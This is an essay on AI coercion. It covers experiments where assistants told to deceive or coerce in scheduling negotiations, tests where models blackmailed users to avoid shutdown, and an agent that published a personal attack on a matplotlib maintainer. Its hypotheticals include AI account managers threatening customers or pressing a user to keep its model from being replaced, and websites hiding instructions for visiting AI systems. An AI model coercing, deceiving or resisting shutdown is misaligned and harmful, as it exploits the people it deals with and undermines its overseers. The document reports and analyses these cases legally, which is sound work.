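The vending games show what models do when told to make money. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead told agents to use a particular kind of pressure and measured how well it worked. In one experiment, two AI assistants negotiated a meeting time for their users. The researchers told the first to get its preferred slot by persuasion, deception or coercion. For coercion, they gave it tools that could penalize the other side, and the other assistant would see the penalties in system alerts. In baseline runs, the first assistant negotiated fairly for its user.

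| Instruction to the first assistant | Won its preferred slot | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% at most |

In the baseline runs, the first assistant won its preferred slot 2.7% of the time. The coercion runs stopped after eight messages, while the others could continue for twelve. The 44.7% figure is therefore an upper bound, since some of the unfinished negotiations might have ended in agreement.

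Coercion made the first assistant about twenty times as likely to get the slot it wanted, but its user gained little on average. The researchers scored the preferred slot as 1, an acceptable slot as 0.5, and a bad slot or no meeting as 0. If every baseline run that missed the preferred slot had ended in an acceptable one, the average would have been about 0.51. Under coercion, 44.7% of runs ended in no meeting, so the average was at most about 0.54.

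Most of the breakdowns happened when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the receiving assistant. In the persuasion runs, it typically offered a compromise slot, which the first assistant turned down. Neither assistant lost much if the meeting never happened, whereas a person who depends on the other side for something essential couldn't hold out so easily. The results may therefore understate what coercion could achieve against a business that needs its supplier.

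It is also unclear how much of the effect came from threats. Assistants told only to persuade won their preferred slot 13 times as often as at baseline, and their negotiations broke down in a similar pattern. Some of the gain from coercion may therefore have come from refusing to compromise, which is ordinary hard bargaining. A court asking whether a threat caused an agreement would need to separate the effect of the threat from the effect of that refusal.

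The Claude models almost never made threats, even when instructed to. Across all the paper's coercion experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a threat in 4 of 2,240 runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 17 of 2,221. All of these were in the scheduling negotiation, where the models threatened to file a negative review or report about the other assistant. In the paper's tests of automated oversight, some other companies' models made threats in nearly every run, but the agents deciding whether to approve their requests never gave the threats as a reason for approving.

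The threatened reviews are a small example of the problem James Lindgren identified in blackmail. A review of an assistant's conduct exists to inform other people, so an assistant that agrees to withhold a deserved complaint in return for a Tuesday meeting is trading away information that belongs to them. Threatening an undeserved complaint is closer to Uncool's threat of slander.

The Claude results contrast with the supply threat by the early version of Mythos Preview, though the models and instructions were different. An explicit instruction to coerce may make it obvious that a model should refuse. An instruction to maximise profit doesn't mention coercion, so a model could arrive at a threat gradually, first selling stock to a competitor and only later identifying the competitor's dependence on that supply. If so, tests that directly ask for threats will miss some of the cases that matter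 most in commerce.

It is also unclear whether a model would recognise its own proposal as a threat. Smith and colleagues cite work by Karbing and colleagues (2026) on how AI agents reason about threats and offers, but that work did not test how effectively agents use them. A demanding test would change only the baseline and keep the proposal's wording the same. "Follow our prices and we will sell to you at $0.90" is an offer to a stranger, but it may be a threat to a customer who already has a contract at that price. A model that classified proposals by their tone would classify both the same way.

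### Blackmail, in tests and outside them

In the best-known experiments on AI coercion, Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave models from several companies invented scenarios and found that they would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on these tests with later Claude models. The paper's new case studies concern other failures, such as secretly altering code and helping a user hide fraud.

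They also describe an incident that happened outside any test. An autonomous agent called MJ Rathbun, running on the open-source agent software OpenClaw, proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. When a human maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to coerce him into accepting it.

The agent's leverage was the maintainer's reputation, which anyone with a website can damage, and it controlled nothing he depended on. The attack appeared after he had already refused the code, with no proposal beforehand. Under Nozick's definition, punishing someone for a past refusal is coercion only if it comes with a threat about what happens next. But a post that stays online while the agent waits for a different answer clearly implies that reversing the decision might end the attack. On the moral baseline, this implied proposal was a threat, because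 the maintainer was entitled to reject the code without suffering for it.

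## Who answers for pressure applied by an AI

The agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer was software, and no court can order software to pay damages or return money. Anyone who gives in to an AI's threat has to bring any claim against a person or company, who may reply that they never told the AI to threaten anybody.

Suppose a café owner has paid a bookkeeping company for a year's service. Three days before her tax return is due, the company's AI account manager says it will suspend her account unless she buys two more years for £600. She has no other copy of her records, so she pays. The company may have written that message itself. Or it may only have told the AI to increase renewals, and the AI found that threats work on customers with a deadline. In another version, the AI demands that she write to the company asking it not to replace the current model, a letter the company doesn't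 want.

### Treating the AI's acts as the company's

Legislation on automated contracts generally treats the software as a tool. Almost every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. Under section 14, two programs can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing. A program can also form one with a person who knowingly completes the deal by taking steps they are "free to refuse to perform". The café owner might argue that she wasn't free to refuse, but she would still have to rely on the ordinary law because the section doesn't define duress.

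In July 2024 the UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can copy into their own legislation. It published the law with a guide for lawmakers (UNCITRAL, 2025). Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who "uses the system for that purpose", unless the parties have agreed on a different procedure. The user can't avoid attribution by showing that the outcome was unexpected. The guide suggests identifying the user by looking at who deployed the system, controlled its settings and benefited. On all three factors, the user is the bookkeeping company, even if another firm trained the model. The Model Law leaves the company free to pursue that firm separately.

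Because the parties can agree on their own procedure, a company might try to write into its terms that threats made by its AI are not its own. Article 10 should make this difficult, since a party can't normally escape the consequences of breaking a legal rule just because it used an automated system. A court might also find such a clause unconscionable. Businesses may soon have standard wording to choose from. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains terms drafted for the European Law Institute, which had not approved them as of the May draft.

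Article 8 of the Model Law, which is optional, could give the company another argument. It stops one party from relying on an automated action that the other could not reasonably have expected, if the first party knew or should have known this. The company might say that it could not reasonably have expected the threat and that the café owner must have realised this. But the guide's examples concern someone trying to enforce the unexpected output, such as a contract term that the software got wrong, whereas the café owner wants to escape a contract. It would be very odd if the company could disown the threat and keep the £600 it produced.

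The guide distinguishes attribution from liability. Even if a court treats the threat as the company's act, it may still have to ask what the company knew or intended.

### Chatbots in court

The best-known decision on responsibility for a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot said that passengers could apply for its reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, so Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied afterwards. The airline refused because its policy, set out on another page of its website, didn't allow applications after purchase.

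Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and ordered it to pay about C$650 in damages plus interest and fees. It also saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the site against another. By the same reasoning, the café owner shouldn't have to ring head office to find out whether the AI's threat was authorised.

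This was a small-claims decision about negligent misrepresentation, which requires carelessness but not an intention to mislead. A German appeal court, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, has since reached a similar result. It held a medical practice responsible for false statements by its website's chatbot and rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026).

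A Chinese court, by contrast, refused to hold a provider to its chatbot's promise. In June 2025 a user called Liang asked an AI system about a university, and it invented a campus. When Liang objected, it said it would pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court, as Sixth Tone reports. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan, and the court dismissed the claim in January 2026. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the court did not regard the promise as an expression of the provider's intent, and held that an AI can't act as anyone's agent or representative.

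The Canadian and Chinese decisions are easier to reconcile if we consider what each company used its system for. Air Canada used its chatbot to tell passengers about fares. Liang's provider offered a system that answered questions, and presumably wasn't using it to award compensation. The bookkeeping company is much more like Air Canada, because it put the AI in charge of renewals. But a company that relied on the Hangzhou reasoning to avoid its AI's promises would have trouble explaining why its customers' promises to the same AI should bind them.

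There is little English case law on who is liable for harm caused by AI. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, published a non-binding legal statement on the subject. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, notes that courts have often cited the group's earlier statements. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports the taskforce's view that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI, in the way an employer is for an employee's wrongs, because an AI is not a legal person.

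That matters less for duress than for claims to damages, because a customer who wants to undo a contract doesn't have to show that an employee committed a civil wrong. The statement gives little direct help with coercion. It covers only non-deliberate harms and leaves out the economic torts, a group of civil wrongs that includes intimidation.

### Intention, bad faith and knowledge

Contract doctrines differ in the mental state they require of the stronger party. The table covers the main doctrines, and some entries are inferences from the cases.

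| Ground for undoing the contract | Intention to coerce | Bad faith in the demand | Knowledge of the other side's weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duress by threatened breach, England | A demand is enough | Relevant, not essential | Not required |
| Lawful act duress, Lord Hodge | Usually part of reprehensible conduct | Not enough alone | Usually part of reprehensible conduct |
| Lawful act duress, Lord Burrows on waivers | Must deliberately create or increase vulnerability | Required | Usually follows from the deliberate conduct |
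| Presumed undue influence, England | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Unconscionability, Australia | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Unconscionability, England | Culpable exploitation | Not required by that name | Required in practice |
| Unconscionability, Canada | Not required | Not required | Not required |

Intention is probably the least troublesome of the three. Atlas's manager wanted to avoid losing money on Kafco's baskets and needn't have wished Kafco any harm. What mattered was that Kafco faced a demand backed by a threat to break a contract. Contract law usually judges such communications by how a reasonable person would understand them. The café owner was threatened with the suspension of a service she had already paid for, and the threat was the same whether a manager or the AI came up with it. She therefore has a good claim of duress in either case.

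Intention matters more if the café owner sues for deceit. Suppose the AI made up the scheduled suspension. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports the taskforce's view that deceit requires intention or recklessness by the AI's developer or user. She would struggle to prove either if the company had no idea its AI was giving false information.

Bad faith is harder to apply. In the earlier example, a provider knows it has overcharged a small business by £5,000, and its AI cuts the customer's usage limits until the customer drops its refund claim. Suppose only a billing clerk knew about the overcharge, a sales manager had told the AI to settle complaints cheaply, and the AI cut the limits without being told to. Nobody at the company both knew about the debt and decided to make the demand. English courts have been reluctant to find a company dishonest by combining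 the states of mind of several innocent people.

Lord Burrows's test may avoid this problem, because it depends on whether a threatener with no defence genuinely believes that it has one. If nobody at the company has considered the claim, nobody there believes it has a defence. Read literally, the test would therefore catch an automated demand more easily than one made by a manager who had persuaded himself that the company owed nothing. It seems strange to call this lack of belief bad faith, but the result is fair, because a company shouldn't benefit from arranging for nobody to consider whether it owes money.

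Under *Amadio*, a claimant must prove that the other party knew of their weakness. This requirement raises the problem most directly because AI systems can be good at detecting weakness. An AI may work out that a customer is confused or frightened without any employee reading the conversation.

### Quoine v B2C2

*Quoine v B2C2*, decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal in 2020, is the leading case on what a company knows when its software makes a contract. It concerned trades on a cryptocurrency exchange in April 2017 at about 250 times the market price. B2C2, a trading firm, used software written by one of its directors, Mr Boonen. If the exchange ran short of orders, the software would offer to sell ether, a cryptocurrency, at 10 bitcoin per ether.

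Quoine, which ran the exchange, failed to update some of its systems. Orders dried up, and the exchange automatically closed the positions of two traders who had borrowed to trade by buying ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued because Quoine's terms said that completed trades were irreversible.

Quoine argued that the traders had made a mistake and that B2C2 had taken advantage of it, so the court had to decide what B2C2 knew, although no human there had been aware of the trades when they happened. The majority held that for a deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input, the court should look at the programmer's state of mind from when the program is written until the contract is made. The court should also consider whether the person running the program learned of a mistake during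 that time and left it running to profit.

Commentators had objected that no programmer can know about a mistake that hasn't happened yet. The majority replied that the programmer need only have had the type of mistake in mind. The question was whether Mr Boonen knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the price, and whether he was acting to exploit that. He had chosen the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, so Quoine lost.

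Lord Mance, an English judge sitting in the Singapore court, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. Mr Boonen himself emailed Quoine the next morning about a "major Quoine database breakdown". Lord Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and he didn't think people who use them accept every result of an obvious malfunction.

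### When nobody programmed the tactic

The majority's approach works because B2C2's program could only do what Mr Boonen had told it to do. The trial judge had noted that the law would need to develop for an AI that might be said to have "a mind of its own". The law firm Kingsley Napley observed that the case would have been much harder if the software had chosen the price limits itself.

Suppose an Australian company tells its AI to maximise revenue from a service that normally costs $300. On 1 March the AI finds that recently bereaved customers rarely question a price and starts charging them $900. A manager finds out on 20 March and leaves it running. Under the majority's approach, a customer who paid on 25 March can show that the company knew, but one who paid on 10 March probably can't, even though the AI treated them both the same way.

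She might argue that the company should have expected this kind of pressure, especially now that models in the vending simulations have made a competitor dependent on them and exploited that dependence. But knowing that an AI might find a bad tactic isn't the same as designing it to use one. It also isn't clear whose foresight should count. The developer who trained the model knew nothing about this service, and the employee who wrote the instructions may not have understood what the model could do.

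Lord Mance's approach would treat the two customers alike, because an honest manager who had read either conversation would have seen what was wrong. The majority thought it artificial to imagine a human reviewing a deal when both sides had chosen to trade without one. That is a good objection for professional traders, but a bereaved customer hasn't made that choice. A stronger objection is that Lord Mance's approach could make a company responsible when neither the AI nor any employee noticed a customer's weakness. Australian law would not normally hold a company responsible if its human salesman had missed the same signs.

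A narrower rule would treat the company as knowing whatever its AI detected and used in setting the terms. In this example, the AI detected the customer's bereavement and tripled the price because of it. A company usually can't deny knowing what its salesman noticed while making a sale, and it shouldn't gain an advantage by replacing him with software. The customer could prove her case from the AI's logs, or by showing that the AI quoted $300 when she removed any mention of the death.

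No court has adopted this rule. UNCITRAL's members considered a provision on state of mind, and someone suggested looking at the system's design and the circumstances in which the user put it into operation. The members left the provision out because legal systems vary. The narrower rule seems better suited to undoing contracts than to punishing companies. Returning $600 to the customer only takes away what the company gained, whereas punitive damages or a finding of deceit should require a person who did something wrong.

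### Pressure from somebody else's AI

Sometimes the AI that applies the pressure doesn't belong to the other party to the contract. Suppose one company's shopping assistant tells a user that it will delete her saved documents unless she buys travel insurance from a separate company, which has made no threat itself.

In American law, section 175 of the *Restatement* allows the victim to undo such a contract unless the other party acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the duress, and either gave value or relied materially on the deal. An insurer that had already paid a claim under the policy would have given value. If it also acted in good faith and had no reason to know of the threat, it could hold the user to the contract, and the user would have to pursue the assistant's operator.

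Under English law, the outcome also depends on what the other party knew or should have found out. In *Etridge*, the House of Lords held that a bank must take precautions whenever a wife guarantees her husband's debts, even if it has no particular reason to suspect him. The bank usually does this by getting a solicitor to confirm that she has had advice. In June 2025, the UK Supreme Court extended this rule in *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank* to joint loans where more than a trivial part of the money pays off one partner's own debts.

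These rules suggest how a court could treat companies that sell through other people's AI systems. If 5% of the insurer's customers normally cancel within two weeks, but 40% of those referred by this assistant do, the insurer has reason to ask what the assistant is telling them. If the insurer also pays the assistant's operator a large commission on each sale, the risk should be obvious even without the figures. A rule requiring every seller to check every AI that sends it a customer would be harder to justify.

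The insurer could not call itself an innocent third party if it had placed hidden instructions on its website for visiting AI systems to pressure their users. It would have caused the threat, even though it used another company's software to deliver it.

### Can an AI coerce anyone?

A court can hold a company responsible without deciding whether its AI coerced anyone, but philosophers disagree about whether an AI could. Nozick's definition of coercion requires the coercer to have a purpose. The bookkeeping company's AI behaves as if it wants the café owner to renew. It might repeat the threat when she hesitates and withdraw it when she pays. If an intention is just a pattern of behavior like this, one could say the AI intends to coerce her, but not if intention requires consciousness or caring about the outcome. UNCITRAL describes automated systems as tools with no independent will, but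 that description is meant to assign responsibility and isn't evidence about what AI systems are like.

On an account such as Feinberg's, coercion depends mainly on what the proposal does to the victim's choices. The café owner must pay or miss her tax deadline whether or not the AI has intentions. But events can also limit people's choices without coercing them, as when a storm leaves a driver with only an expensive toll road.

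One difference is that the storm makes no proposal, and won't stop if the driver pays. A car park barrier is a closer comparison, because it lifts only for people who pay. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), which the Singapore court discussed, Lord Denning said that the owner of an automatic ticket machine makes an offer by holding it out as ready to take money. Similarly, an owner who sets a barrier to stay down until drivers who agreed to pay £5 have paid £500 is threatening them, whether or not the barrier can be said to have intentions.

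The comparison is weaker when an AI improvises the demand, because the company didn't choose it. The company might say that its malfunctioning software was an unlucky circumstance, like the storm. Drawing on Wertheimer, Kiener and Patterson suggest deciding such mixed cases by asking whether people in that position still benefit from being able to make a binding agreement. A stranded driver does, because otherwise nobody would send a tow truck. The café owner gains much less from being able to bind herself to the company whose system is threatening her.

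Kiener and Patterson also describe the parties to a contract by their function, meaning how each acts towards the other, so their account of disqualification applies to firms as well as individuals. It requires each party to show respect for the other's choices in its conduct. The bookkeeping company would fail that requirement if its system threatened customers, however well-meaning its managers were. Kiener and Patterson compare this with a confession obtained by torture, where the disqualification extends to the judiciary even though the judge tortured nobody. A company that insists on payment after learning how its AI obtained the agreement is in a similar position to the judge.

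Undoing the contract is fair even to a company that tested its AI carefully and had no reason to expect a threat, because the company loses only a sale that it wouldn't have made without the threat. If it had to pay for the café owner's other losses as well, its precautions should count in its favour.

Whether the AI itself can coerce matters most when it demands something that nobody else wants. If the café owner writes to the company asking it to keep the old model, she isn't serving any human's purpose. Either the AI coerced her or nobody did, and if nobody did, what happened to her was more like an accident. The functional view already counts firms as parties, so it doesn't obviously exclude an AI from being one in its own right. But a firm can own property, make promises and be sued for breaking them, and current AI systems can't. The café owner has no contract to undo. If the threat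 cost her money, her claim would be that the company was careless in letting the AI make it.

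## Statutory tests for pressure on consumers and users

Even with a good claim of duress, the café owner has to decide whether £600 is worth a lawsuit. Smaller sums will almost never be worth one. Suppose a storage company's AI tells 50,000 users in England to pay £10 or lose their files, and they all pay. Starting a court claim for £10 costs £35, which a user gets back only by winning. As Harrison observed about undue influence, a company that repays only the people who sue keeps most of what it took.

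The users would also have trouble suing together, because each must prove duress separately, and a user with a backup has a weaker claim than one without. An AI system can make suing together even harder by wording the message differently for each person. A user who gets the £10 back has undone only one contract, which doesn't stop the company from sending the same message to other users.

Consumer protection statutes avoid some of these problems because they apply to the company's practice rather than the individual contract. A regulator can ask whether a message is likely to make an ordinary customer pay, and the company's own tests of which wording works best may answer that question.

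### Aggressive practices in the EU and Britain

The main EU statute is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, or *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005). Under article 8, a trader's practice is aggressive, and therefore banned, if:

- it involves harassment, coercion or undue influence;
- it significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice or conduct, or is likely to;
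- it thereby causes the consumer to make a decision about the product that they would not otherwise have made, or is likely to.

The factors to consider under Article 9 include the timing and persistence of the practice, threatening language, and any threat to do something the trader can't legally do. They also include exploiting a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement, if the trader knows about it. Another factor, especially relevant to digital services, is whether the trader puts onerous or disproportionate obstacles in the way of a consumer who wants to end the contract or switch to a competitor.

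The directive defines undue influence as "exploiting a position of power in relation to the consumer" to apply pressure, in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. The equitable doctrine of the same name is quite different and mostly protects people who trusted somebody. The retired teacher whose AI adviser recommended its owner's expensive fund has a good case in equity but may not have one under article 8, because the adviser applied no pressure. (Hiding the owner's interest could still be a misleading omission, which the directive bans separately.) The storage company's users are in the opposite position, because they never trusted the company to look after their interests, but it uses its power over their files to make them pay.

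The statutory test also comes closer than English contract law to treating unequal power as a reason to intervene. An unlawful threat is only one factor in article 9, so a lawful threat can be aggressive even without the highly reprehensible conduct that Lord Hodge required in *Times Travel*.

The phrase "informed decision" is hard to apply to threats, because a user who reads "pay £10 or I will lock your files" is well informed. In *Orange Polska* (2019), the EU Court of Justice considered customers who had to sign a phone contract while a courier waited at the door. The court held that this wasn't aggressive in itself if the customers had been able to read the terms beforehand. But it could become aggressive if, for example, the courier warned that a delay would mean worse terms later or the suspension of the customer's service. Neither warning necessarily misinforms the customer, so the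 court seems to have been concerned with whether people can think clearly under pressure as well as with what they know. On that reading, the storage company's message is probably aggressive.

The directive protects only consumers. Max-EuP 2012's *Commercial Practices, Aggressive*, an entry in an encyclopedia of European private law, notes that dealings between businesses fall outside the directive, though member states may regulate those themselves. Loral, Kafco, Times Travel and the café owner therefore could not have relied on it.

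Since 2022, EU countries have had to give consumers harmed by unfair practices access to individual remedies, including compensation and, where relevant, a price reduction or the right to end the contract. These remedies make individual claims easier to win but don't reduce the cost of bringing them, so regulators still matter most when the sums are small.

Britain replaced its version of these rules with the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*. Section 228 treats a practice as aggressive if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence, and an aggressive practice is unfair if it is likely to make the average consumer decide differently. The section omits the directive's separate requirement that the practice significantly impair freedom of choice. The factors for assessing a practice include whether it exploits "any vulnerability of a consumer", which looks broader than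 a serious misfortune and might well include loneliness.

Public enforcement under the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* depends on harm to the collective interests of consumers, so the regulator doesn't need to show that each consumer felt coerced. Most of the consumer provisions took effect in April 2025, according to Lewis Silkin's *Our guide to the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* (2025), with rules on subscriptions due in January 2027. The Competition and Markets Authority can now fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court first. Its first cases under these powers, opened in November 2025, concerned hidden fees and sales pressure by companies such as ticket resellers and driving schools, not AI systems.

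The average consumer is a poor standard when an AI treats every customer differently. A message that would not sway most people may work very well on the 2% of users the system sends it to. The directive partly allows for this by judging some practices from the viewpoint of the average member of a vulnerable group. But the group must be clearly identifiable, and the drafters did not have in mind groups such as users who sounded frightened the night before.

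### The AI Act's bans on manipulation and exploitation

The EU's AI Act contains two bans aimed at this sort of influence. Because they protect people in general, they could help a café owner as well as a consumer. The table sets out what a regulator must show.

| | Manipulation, article 5(1)(a) | Exploitation, article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Selling, deploying or using an AI system | Selling, deploying or using an AI system |
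| Method | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Aim or effect | Materially distorting behaviour | Materially distorting behaviour |
| Decision | Appreciably impairs the ability to make an informed decision, and leads to a decision the person would not otherwise have made | No separate requirement |
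| Harm | Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it |

The law firm Arthur Cox stresses in *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* that all of these conditions must be met. A regulator that proves manipulation but not significant harm will lose. The storage company might avoid liability on that ground, since £10 is a small loss to most people, although harm can build up over time, according to the Act's recitals.

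The company has another defence against the first ban: its threat was open. The Act's prohibitions mention manipulation, deception and exploitation, but not coercion. An AI that invents a midnight deadline is using a deceptive technique, but one that truthfully and plainly announces a real lock may not be using any technique the ban covers, even though its threat is more dangerous. The directive on unfair practices would work much better against an open threat like this.

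The second ban also has a gap. It covers only vulnerability due to age, disability or a social or economic situation, which may not include a lonely adult who will pay anything to keep an AI companion. The recitals' examples of the last category include people in extreme poverty and members of ethnic minorities. Someone grieving for a parent may fall outside the ban even if the system detects the grief and raises its price in response.

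On the other hand, both bans cover effects as well as aims. The first refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that it applies even when nobody intended to manipulate anyone. This matters for a company whose AI discovered a manipulative tactic by itself, because in contract law the company could argue about whose intention and knowledge count.

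The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (European Commission, 2025) try to distinguish manipulation from ordinary selling. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, they treat an AI system as likely to be engaging in "lawful persuasion" if it operates transparently, helps people give free and informed consent, and complies with the relevant law. This test is sensible but partly circular, because deciding whether the persuasion was lawful requires deciding whether the consent was free.

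Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the guidelines are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of annual worldwide turnover, Pingen (2025) reports. The Commission and national authorities began a broader phase of enforcement on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The first real test came in October and concerned incidents at AI laboratories, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). No regulator appears to have fined a company under either ban by early December 2026, so nobody knows how much harm counts as significant or how an authority would prove that a chatbot distorted someone's behaviour.

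From 2 December 2026, Article 5 also bans AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Consent must be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". Most of those words come from the EU's data protection law, and European regulators have argued with Meta for years about "freely given" and "specific".

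### Consent or pay

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company use personal data only on certain grounds, one of which is consent. Consent is not freely given if the person has no genuine choice or can't refuse without detriment. Under article 7(4), a court must also pay close attention to whether the company made its service conditional on consent to data use that the service doesn't need.

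In 2019 the German competition authority banned Meta, then called Facebook, from combining users' data from different sources without their consent. In July 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled in the dispute (case C-252/21) that a dominant company can still obtain valid consent, but that its dominance is an important factor in whether consent was free, and the company must prove that it was. Users must be able to refuse particular uses of their data without giving up the service, so the company must offer them an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

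Meta relied on those last few words for a new business model. From November 2023, Facebook and Instagram users in Europe had to accept personalised advertising, pay for a version without ads (€9.99 a month on the web), or stop using the services.

In April 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data regulators, responded in Opinion 08/2024 that large platforms would in most cases fail to obtain valid consent if they offered only those two choices. It said they should consider adding a free option without behavioural advertising. The Board also counted being cut off from a service as a possible detriment when people rely on it for their social or professional lives. This is unusually close to the idea of dependence, since a user whose friends are all on Instagram can't replace it by downloading a different app.

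The European Commission was meanwhile investigating Meta under the Digital Markets Act, which imposes extra duties on the largest platforms, known as gatekeepers. Gatekeepers must obtain consent that meets the GDPR's standard before combining data from their different services for advertising, and must offer people who refuse a less personalised but equivalent alternative. Euronews (2026) reports that the Commission fined Meta €200 million on 23 April 2025 because the original model gave users no genuine choice. The fine was roughly half a day's revenue for Meta, based on Euronews's figure of about €150 billion for 2024.

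By then Meta had changed the model. In November 2024 it cut the subscription price by 40% and added free "less personalised" ads, which it says use 90% less data, according to PPC Land's *Meta challenges Commission decision on Digital Markets Act compliance*. Meta made more changes in June 2025 and January 2026. In *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026), BEUC, the main European consumer organisation, accepts that Meta has made improvements, such as removing a screen that told people they were "all set" before they had reached the choice about how much of their data it would use. But BEUC objects that the less personalised option still appears only after users have chosen to see ads, and that Meta interrupts it with ad breaks that having less data doesn't make necessary.

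An example shows why the ad breaks matter. Suppose a user values the service at €15 a month and would pay €1 to avoid ordinary ads, €4 to avoid full tracking or €1 to avoid limited tracking, and a further €5 to avoid the ad breaks. The table rounds subscription prices to the nearest euro.

| Choices available | Accept full tracking | Pay | Accept limited tracking | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 10 | 5 | Not available | 0 |
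| Lower price, limited tracking with ad breaks | 10 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Lower price, limited tracking without ad breaks | 10 | 9 | 13 | 0 |

The user accepts full tracking in the first two rows and would refuse it in the third. Adding an option therefore doesn't make consent freer if the company can make that option so bad that nobody wants it. Meta could reply that the breaks make up for the lower revenue from less personalised ads. That would be a fair point about the cost of running the service, but it doesn't make the two versions equivalent.

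The table also shows that the two sides disagree about the baseline, which depends on what Meta owes its users. If Meta owes nobody a social network, the baseline is 0 and its original proposal was quite a good offer. If it owes users an equivalent service with limited tracking, the baseline is 13, and a user who refused both original choices fell to 0. The regulators measured the proposal against something like the second baseline, though they didn't call it a threat.

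Meta's case is stronger than its critics sometimes admit. The Court of Justice did mention a fee, and many European newspapers ask readers to accept tracking or pay, often with their regulators' approval. According to MLex's *Meta contests EU fine for breaching DMA at court* (2025), Meta argues in its appeal to the General Court that the Commission misinterpreted an earlier judgment, wrongly assessed the version without ads, ignored the views of data protection authorities and refused Meta access to information. Britain's data regulator took a softer line in September 2025, accepting a plain choice between personalised ads and a subscription after Meta had cut its proposed starting price to £2.99 a month on the web.

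However, PPC Land's timeline overstates the 2023 judgment by describing the court as approving the choice between a subscription and free personalised ads. Meta's subscription didn't exist yet, and the court left open when a fee is necessary and how much is appropriate. Meta's argument is stronger against the Board's broad opinion than against the fine, because the Digital Markets Act adds a duty the court was not considering, to provide an equivalent, less personalised service.

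Neither dispute seems to be over, so users who faced the choice in November 2023 still don't know, three years later, whether it was lawful. *Meta appeals to EU top court* (Newman, 2025) reports that a lower court rejected Meta's challenge to the Board's opinion as inadmissible and "manifestly" unfounded, and that Meta appealed to the Court of Justice in July 2025. No judgment on the fine appears to have come out by early December 2026. In March 2026 BEUC was asking the Commission to impose periodic penalties where appropriate, and national consumer authorities were still conducting a joint investigation.

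Regulators can move faster when they think waiting would cause permanent damage. Meta banned other companies' AI assistants from WhatsApp, then let them back in for a fee. An interim order published in October 2026 requires Meta to restore the earlier terms, including free service messages, for up to three years while the European Commission investigates. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* notes that Meta argued unsuccessfully that the assistants didn't need WhatsApp. The order in effect makes the earlier terms the baseline, at least for now. In contract law, the assistants' makers would have been in much the same position as Times Travel, which also faced a powerful company that had changed its terms.

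### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation that would replace the directive on unfair practices and apply directly in every member state. Its explanatory memorandum observes that digital technology lets unfair practices affect consumers "at scale". The proposal keeps the ban on aggressive practices. Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it. If they adopt it, companies would have 12 months to prepare after it enters into force.

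EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains the proposed law article by article, including the changes most useful for AI services. Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, whatever the trader's business model. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for widespread infringements. The definition of vulnerable consumers would expand to include people whose judgement is impaired by a serious misfortune, so a grieving customer could qualify without belonging to a recognisable group.

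In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome that change and note that the proposal also makes clear that continuing to use a service counts as a transactional decision. A companion app that guilt-trips a user into staying after they say goodbye could then break the rules even if the user never spends money.

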